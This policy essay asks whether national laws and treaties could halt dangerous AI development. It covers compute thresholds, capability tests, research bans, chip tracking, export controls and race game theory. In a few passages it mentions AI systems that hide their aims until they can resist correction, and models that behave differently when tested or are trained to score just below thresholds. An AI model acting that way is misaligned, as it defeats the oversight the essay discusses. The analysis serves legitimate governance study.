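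This is good evidence that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within days when the president wants to. It is weaker evidence that the government could prevent displacement in the same way. The order did not end Anthropic's work on more capable models, and a president who can impose such controls at will can also lift them. Members of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, and a software firm sued.

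Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the US government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Their simplest option, a temporary pause, supports this because officials would not first have to judge whether a model was safe or design a licensing system. The group adds that preparation would make a slowdown more effective and less costly. But its claim is about what the government could administer. Someone with legal authority would still have to order the slowdown, and the person best placed to do so opposes it.

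### Halting first and writing the rules later

A law can save time by stopping development before officials have worked out the details. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does this with a pause that lasts until the new department has issued its rules. In December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

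Under most laws, companies can carry on as before until the rules are ready, so they benefit from delay. A pause would halt development until then, which would give companies a reason to help officials finish quickly. But a pause could do great damage if the regulator never became able to approve anything, and legislators who fear this will be reluctant to vote for one.

The SAFE AI Act takes a middle course with its early emergency power, which requires a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The original FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October also requires an imminent risk. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could suspend a model.

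These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they suit a sudden accident better than recursive self-improvement. If each model is slightly better at AI research than the last, no single step may look like an immediate danger until people have lost the ability to intervene. Officials would also need to know what was happening inside the companies. If SAFE's testing rules are among the provisions that start after 18 months, officials would spend those months with the power to stop a model but no reliable way to know when to use it. They might have to learn of a danger from the company itself, a whistleblower or, as the EU did in 2026, the press.

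### Laws that wait for a trigger

Skladany proposes that legislators pass contingent laws now, so that they don't have to vote in the middle of a crisis. Some rules would have a trigger, taking effect once AI reached a stated capability or caused a stated effect. Others would follow a sliding scale, tightening gradually as models improved. His examples include bans on whole classes of model and a limit on letting AI systems physically make the biological agents they design. A legislature could similarly require a pause in AI research as soon as models passed an agreed test of their ability to do that research unaided.

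A law with such a trigger could appeal to people who disagree about timing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, the trigger may not be reached for decades, and the law will restrict almost nothing until then. If Wiblin is right, the law will apply in 2027 without another vote. Companies would also know in advance what to expect, which Skladany considers good for investment.

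A trigger works only if legislators choose the right capability, and Amodei's experience with fixed lists suggests that they could easily choose one that turns out to be harmless and overlook the one that matters. A company that knew the test could avoid it, train its models to score just below the threshold, or keep its best model away from the testers. The legislature could also change its mind. The EU set the date for its high-risk rules two years in advance, then postponed it in the final week. Legislators would face much greater pressure to delay a trigger that was about to halt the most valuable companies in the country.

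### Whether a warning would come early enough

Emergency laws need an event that frightens people but leaves them in control, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to resist correction may give no such warning.

Faster AI research would also leave lawmakers less time to act on a warning. If progress ran at ten times its present rate, which is within the range Wiblin considers possible, the 45 days between the September 11 attacks and the signing of the Patriot Act would bring as much progress as 450 days do now. An emergency law passed that quickly might therefore be in time before AI research is automated, but too late afterwards. Once research is automated, officials would need to already have the power to stop development and be prepared to use it within days.

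A warning could also lead to a law that does little to prevent AI from displacing humans. If terrorists used a model to make a virus that killed thousands of people, Congress might quickly restrict biological data and the sale of laboratory equipment, and require companies to remove knowledge of viruses from their models. Those measures could save many lives, but automated AI research would continue as before, and legislators who had just passed a major AI law might see little need for another.

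## Whether limits on development can be measured and enforced

Officials with the power to stop a training run must first learn that it exists and breaks a rule. Legislators have tried to make this possible mainly by defining their limits in terms of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages of this approach: engineers have established ways to measure compute, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and whoever operates or monitors the data centre can check the figure. By contrast, nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

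### Why laws count computation

For today's language models, a good estimate takes one line of arithmetic, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls the standard formula:

C = 6ND

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, processing takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

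Ten thousand H100 chips running at half speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Rahman points out that the data centres for such runs use so much power and land that satellite images and electricity records reveal them.

The chips also come from few factories and companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and only three companies at the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A government that can influence those companies and their suppliers can keep chips from people who break its rules.

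So far, governments have made little use of these advantages. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. A developer that lied about a large training run would risk exposure through its staff, cloud provider or electricity bill, but no instrument would detect the lie automatically.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

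Compute is a measure of what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in three years if *g* is 3, or about 4.6 × 10²² if *g* is 6.

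Both results are far below the EU's threshold and even further below the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's law. They are below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training, but above the 10²² at which developers would need approval. The next table shows how quickly the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall below both of the treaty's limits.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until it takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it takes less than 10²² FLOP |
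|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 years | 14.7 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10²² | 1 year | 3 years |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 9 months | 2.3 years |

Researchers have published estimates close to every row of the table. The familiar threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. In that analysis, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 6.3). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the analysis as one of its main inputs.

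The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score. Among models built in the same way, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

score = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). With the paper's values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, the factor is about six. But *k* was estimated from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Two of them imply a yearly factor of four or five, and the third implies 20. The full range runs from one, which means no progress, to 50.

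Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* reviews published estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. It gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval from two to 50, but cautions that this estimate could easily change. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year with the data and model size held fixed. This leaves out gains from better data, so it probably understates how fast a legal compute threshold weakens.

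MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of these central estimates. It tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given capability, and finds that this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. For the following year it forecast a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from two to 200. MIRI favours a halt, and a rapid fall in the compute needed is a reason to start one early, so its estimate deserves some extra scrutiny. But the measure is the right one for a law, because a law has to stop later companies from reaching a dangerous capability as well as the first.

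A strict limit on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to a new type of network, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers held below 10²⁴ FLOP could not benefit from methods that help only at larger scales. However, this evidence comes from small experiments that the researchers extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. According to the Epoch AI article, much of the progress also probably came from better data, which might help small runs just as much.

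Legislators also face pressure to raise thresholds. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ for this reason. A law meant to cover only the leading companies has to raise its threshold over time, while one meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower it.

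An automatic formula could lower the threshold without a new vote each time, but legislators would have to choose the rate. Depending on which end of Epoch AI's interval is right, the threshold would need to be divided by eight or by 125,000 after three years, so an agency would have to revise it as evidence came in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that laws use compute, if at all, as a first filter to identify developers who need closer examination. An outdated threshold does less harm in that role than in MIRI's treaty, which prohibits training above it. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their treaty took effect, a model trained at the threshold could be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

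### What a limit on training misses

After the main stage of training, developers train models further on particular tasks and run them for longer on each problem, which takes more compute. Ansari reports that further training typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and is so common that regulators could hardly track it. A law can require a developer to count all the compute it uses for training, but not the compute its customers will later use to run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine, but do not govern what happens after training.

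Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, makes it harder to count the compute behind a model. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute. If a company distils its own large model, an auditor can count the compute for both. If it distils a competitor's model, most of the compute is in the competitor's records, perhaps in another country. The competitor can look for customers who collect unusually many outputs, but some honest customers also send millions of requests. However, Lifland and colleagues conclude that a law that slowed the leading American models would also leave foreign companies with less capable models to copy.

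No limit on training can stop people from using a model once its weights are published, even if the model is catastrophically dangerous. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To stop people from using a published model, a government would have to monitor very small groups of chips everywhere.

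Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and a company that destroyed them all could not prove it to a government. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent dangerous training in the first place. The problem also weakens the provisions in the American and British bills for destroying a superintelligence after someone has built it.

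The assumption that large training runs need large data centres is becoming less reliable. Rahman, another MIRI researcher, estimates that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by spreading them over many small sites, though at a higher cost. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest published experiments. Rahman thinks that chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections could together make such projects detectable again. He also recommends that registration rules count a site's memory as well as its computing speed.

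A training limit also does not control how a company uses a finished model internally. The company could use the model to help find better algorithms without any training run that broke the law. To regulate this, officials would need to know what the company's chips are doing from day to day. Under the proposal by Lifland and colleagues to allow only older models in AI research, auditors would have to decide which of a company's interactions with its models count as AI research, even though an employee might use the same model for a budget and for training code on the same day.

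### Limits on capability

A law could instead limit what models can do. It would cover a distilled model, or one given a long time to think, just as it covers a model trained with enormous compute. But such a law would depend on tests, which are unreliable if a model behaves differently when tested than in ordinary use. Barnett adds that tests often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk or to draw a clear legal line. Scores also depend on how testers word the questions, which tools they give the model and how long they let it work.

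A limit on the *growth* of capabilities, like the bounds that the SAFE AI Act would allow, needs repeated measurements on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines test results into one score and uses simulated data to check how soon that score would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. With moderate noise in the data, detection took two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. On real results, it found that progress had sped up 1.95 times from April 2024, just short of the paper's threshold of a doubling.

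An agency could reasonably use such an alarm to decide which company to visit, but a court would be unlikely to let it close a laboratory on that evidence. Two or three months might also be too long to wait once AI systems did most of the research. The tests can only be run on an existing model, so a prohibited system may exist before anyone knows it is prohibited. Developers can reduce this risk by testing partly trained versions during a run. An agency that learned of large runs in advance from their compute could require these tests.

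### Bans on research

MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well as compute. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. In the United States, a research ban would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

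The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It makes information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule covers even an idea a private citizen works out alone from public sources. A similar AI law could make certain training methods secret from the moment someone thought of them.

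In 1979 the government tried to enforce the secrecy rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the information together from unclassified documents and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might help to bring about nuclear annihilation, a greater harm than wrongly infringing the magazine's freedom. In September a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

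People who fear AI takeover could use the judge's reasoning almost unchanged, but the government would find it harder to persuade a court to block publication of an algorithm than of a bomb design. A more efficient training method also makes translation software and medical models cheaper, and whether it contributes to a catastrophe depends on what many other people do with it. American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

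A law that regulated experiments would be easier to defend in court than one that regulated publications. Governments already restrict experiments on dangerous viruses, and a rule against companies letting AI systems run their research unsupervised would not stop people from writing papers. European governments also have more freedom to restrict publication, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression that are necessary for national security.

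Secrecy is also hard to maintain in practice. In the *Progressive* case, the government won in court but still failed to keep the information secret. Nuclear secrecy had advantages that AI secrecy would lack. Most of the knowledge began in government laboratories, and anyone who learned it still needed uranium or plutonium to build a weapon. AI companies and universities have published their methods for years, and Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish work on training models across distant sites.

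Barnett would rely on regular interviews with researchers to police a research ban, as MIRI's treaty does. Fairly few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might expose a secret project by hiring many of them. The interviews would fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, and they would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as research. If better data drives much of the progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a ban on new algorithms would leave a major source of improvement legal. A ban that included data would apply to everyone who writes, selects or corrects training examples.

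### Tracking the chips

Chips are easier to police than ideas because they are expensive physical objects. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to enforce AI rules through hardware and rated how close each is to being ready for use.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud companies' billing records; electricity monitoring; analysis of trade data; inspections; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | A register of chips; software that checks a chip's location; identity checks on cloud customers |
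| Needs research and development | Secure counters of a chip's operations; proof of what a training run did; remote off switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have approved them cryptographically |

A register would give each advanced chip an identity and record every sale until the chip is destroyed. Location checks could then show whether the chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A faster reply would prove that the chip was closer to Singapore than Guangzhou is.

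According to a study that Ansari cites, a few dozen such servers would be enough, and setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. This is trivial compared with the price of the chips. The check works best for new chips that the manufacturer has prepared for it. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and so wants governments to start tracking before many more chips reach small buyers.

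### The Megaspeed case

US export controls are the main existing attempt to track AI chips. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how well they have worked. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies controlled American technology, and the department will probably refuse most applications, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

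Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

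The claim that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China remains an allegation. The company says it obeys US export controls, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has brought no charges. The Commerce Department's notice, which Eastland and Diaz quote in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, refers only to a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, owns one of them and denies that it ever diverted restricted chips. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls this suspicion groundless, and no court has confirmed it.

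The quantities are large enough to matter for a limit on training. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, about $31,000 each, $4.6 billion would buy nearly 150,000 of them, or fewer if the sum includes servers and cables. That is comparable to the number Barnett says is needed to train a frontier model. Nobody has shown publicly what share of Megaspeed's chips, if any, reached China. But if enforcers can't settle this question about a single large customer, they would have trouble assuring a rival government that no secret training run was under way.

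Better tracking might have helped officials answer the question sooner, but it would not have removed the delay that followed. Officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 but did not restrict the company until November 2026, a few weeks after newspapers made the case a scandal. According to the New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, while House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia or officials' financial interests influenced the outcome. The department had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025.

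Location checks would also have missed Chinese companies renting such chips abroad. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, the kind of arrangement covered by the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips. A chip that never leaves Malaysia can train a model for a company in China, so inspectors need to know who is renting a chip as well as where it is. Identity checks by cloud companies are therefore at least as important as a register of chips.

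Specialists disagree about what the new listing does. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said it would have almost no effect because it lacks a designation that extends it to chips made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips. Congress may add chip restrictions to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

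### Verifying what the chips do

A government that has found a group of chips still has to learn whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. The two kinds of work differ in how they use power, memory and network connections. In tests that Ansari describes, software using these signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody in the data centres tested was trying to deceive the software, and researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate disguise.

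Within one country, the signals may be good enough, because an agency with legal powers can compare them with billing records, enter the building, question engineers under oath and reward employees who report violations. Most of these tools already exist, and a company that falsified its records would need many people to keep quiet. A domestic law on large training runs is therefore mostly enforceable with present technology, if the agency has enough staff and is willing to act.

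Rival governments would want stronger proof without having to reveal their models. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used. An inspector picks two copies, repeats the training between them, and checks that it produces the later one. Both sides would have to trust the computer that repeats the training, and nobody has yet built one that is both efficient and provably secure. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that could confirm what the chip is running, but Ansari reports that this does not yet work across many chips at once, as frontier training requires.

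Secure counters on the chips would be more direct, since they would record the number of operations and could stop a chip that reached its limit. MIRI researchers found in a 2025 assessment, which Ansari cites, that inspectors could visit data centres without any new technology but that mechanisms on the chips were far from ready. Ansari's review also includes an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started in January 2027, the counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Several forecasts put the automation of AI research before then.

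The counters would need to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Ansari compares them to the seals used by nuclear inspectors, which show that a state has opened a container but do not stop it from doing so. To evade the counters, a state would have to alter thousands of its own chips one by one without leaving traces. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip of that type.

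Until such counters exist, a treaty would depend on inspectors in the data centres. If the parties did not trust even that, Barnett describes a last resort in which each state switches off or disconnects its AI chips and lets its rivals' inspectors confirm it. This requires no new technology, but it would also stop people from using existing models.

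## Whether national laws survive international competition

A government can inspect data centres and question researchers only where its law applies. A critic can therefore accept that a national AI law might come in time and that officials could enforce it, yet still think it useless. On this view, a country that restrained its developers would fall behind, and a rival would build the dangerous superintelligence instead, perhaps with less care.

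### The argument that no law can stop it

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases a version of this argument on evolution. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. AI systems fit this description because companies build different ones, copy those that work and abandon the rest. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI to lose out to those that don't. The pressure would be strongest in war. A government that is certain to lose without autonomous weapons may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

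Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion. They argue that people discover technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what they choose. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Britain once banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The three also argue that societies can give up nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, but cannot give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

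Within one country, the fact that competition favours a practice is a weak reason to think no law can stop it. Competition also favours a factory that dumps its waste in a river, until the law makes dumping more expensive than treatment. Hendrycks, who does not conclude that laws must fail, recommends regulating AI like aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years, and thinks rival nations can agree to limit dangerous technologies. The argument is much stronger between states, because no authority above them can punish one that cheats.

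Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor achieves little by abstaining, but it leaves open what would happen if a rule bound all inventors. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the Mechanize claim is unfalsifiable, since its supporters can say that any technology people gave up offered no decisive advantage. He adds that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and that governments made renewable energy competitive by paying for it early. These are good examples of societies choosing what to develop, but weaker evidence that a law could hold back something as profitable as AI, because making an alternative cheaper is easier than forbidding the original.

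Nuclear history is evidence for both sides of this debate. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test, though dozens could probably have built them, so international limits worked on most countries. But a ban on superintelligence would fail completely if nine states broke it.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that barriers can delay a technology. The inevitability argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a law meant to gain time for safety research.

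### The race as a game

The problem between states can be written as a game in which each either restrains its developers or races. Suppose a state values being the only one with an obedient superintelligence at 100 and being left behind at 20. If both restrain, each gets 60. If both race, each gets 50, because each may win but pays for the race. These numbers are invented. If neither government sees any danger of losing control, the payoffs are:

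| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 60; China 60 | US 20; China 100 |
| **US races** | US 100; China 20 | US 50; China 50 |

Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets 50, although each could have had 60 if neither had raced.

Now suppose both governments believe that any race has a 50% chance of ending in displacement, which is worth nothing to either. Every payoff that involves racing falls by half:

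| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 60; China 60 | US 10; China 50 |
| **US races** | US 50; China 10 | US 25; China 25 |

The United States now does better by restraining if China restrains, but still does better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other, and with these numbers a government should restrain if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will.

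The game changes once the danger exceeds 40%, because the expected value of the prize of 100 then falls below the 60 from mutual restraint. That threshold depends on how much governments value the alternative to a race. If they valued a world with ordinary AI at 90, a danger of just over 10% would be enough, which is about what the median AI researcher estimates. Governments also need less trust in each other as the danger grows. At 80%, with the original payoffs, a government should restrain even if it thinks its rival is only 15% likely to do the same.

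However, both sides need to believe in the danger. If only the United States does, China will race, and the United States will then do better by racing too, unless a second racer adds a great deal to the risk. If American participation raised the danger from 50% to over 80%, the United States would do better to hold back even while China raced.

A government's fear of a rival country can outweigh its fear of AI. Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

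Real governments can also revise their choices. If inspectors noticed cheating early enough, the government that had complied could resume development before it had lost much, so misplaced trust would do less harm than in the table.

### How a race reduces safety

Even developers who want to be careful may cut precautions to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

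When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. For *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

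More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand. A leader has a reason to cut precautions if it knows a rival is close behind, but without that knowledge it can't judge what it would gain. Treaty inspections could therefore increase the danger by showing both sides how narrow the lead is, though this matters less if the treaty also limits what they may build.

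The model also shows that a national safety law would fail unless the regulated team's lead in capability were larger than its rival's gain from cutting precautions. Suppose a law holds an American team with a capability of 0.9 to a safety level of 1, so it scores −0.1. A foreign team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0, so it wins, and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

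The teams in the model can neither agree on a common safety level nor decide not to build the system. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might do better by cooperating, for example through joint projects. The model therefore describes the danger of an unregulated race but doesn't predict what would happen under a treaty.

### How much a halt in one country would gain

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

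The estimate is almost a year old, and it compares only models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes use their best models only internally for months, which would make the real gap larger. Chinese companies may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. A gap in test scores is a poor guide to how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months. They think a pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These estimates cover the time others would need to reach today's frontier. Nobody knows how much longer it would take them to reach superintelligence.

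Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are more hopeful about the United States acting alone, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to copy and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. The group previously proposed an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks starting with domestic regulation may be better, as a step towards an agreement.

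How far these views differ depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and normally advance as fast as American ones. If they needed no help, a permanent American halt would delay any future capability by six months, the time Chinese companies would need to catch up. Now suppose copying provides half their speed. They would still catch up in six months, by copying existing models, but would then advance at half the previous rate. A capability that American companies would have reached in two years would take Chinese companies four and a half, a delay of 30 months. The share of China's progress that comes from copying is unknown, and Chinese companies could make up for lost copying by hiring researchers who had left American companies.

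### Export controls

A country that slows its own AI developers may also be able to slow its rivals'. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Export controls on both the chips and the machines can help preserve an American lead, which makes a domestic slowdown less risky. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

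The controls can also work against the same policy. They give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually reduce American influence, and they make it easier for Beijing to see any American safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back. A state that is behind in a race might welcome a halt because it is less likely to win, but it will be reluctant to accept one that leaves its rival with better hardware.

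American policy has also been inconsistent. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. That week, President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that on 20 November he called exports of advanced chips "destructive" and said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad. It adds that he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

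Exempting American companies is hard to justify if the aim is to prevent displacement, because an American company can train an uncontrollable system on chips in Malaysia as easily as a Chinese one can. The exemption makes sense only if the aim is to win the AI race, or if American law limits what the exempt companies may do.

### Earlier bans and treaties

States have tried several times to limit a dangerous technology together, with very different results.

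In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and the plan failed. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. An AI treaty would avoid part of this quarrel if it came early, since no state yet has a superintelligence to give up. But the United States would still have to give up its lead, and each side would have to let its main rival inspect its most valuable industry.

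The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The treaty let five states keep theirs, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it, and many countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A similar treaty for AI that let two powers build superintelligence and barred the rest would not stop those two from losing control of it.

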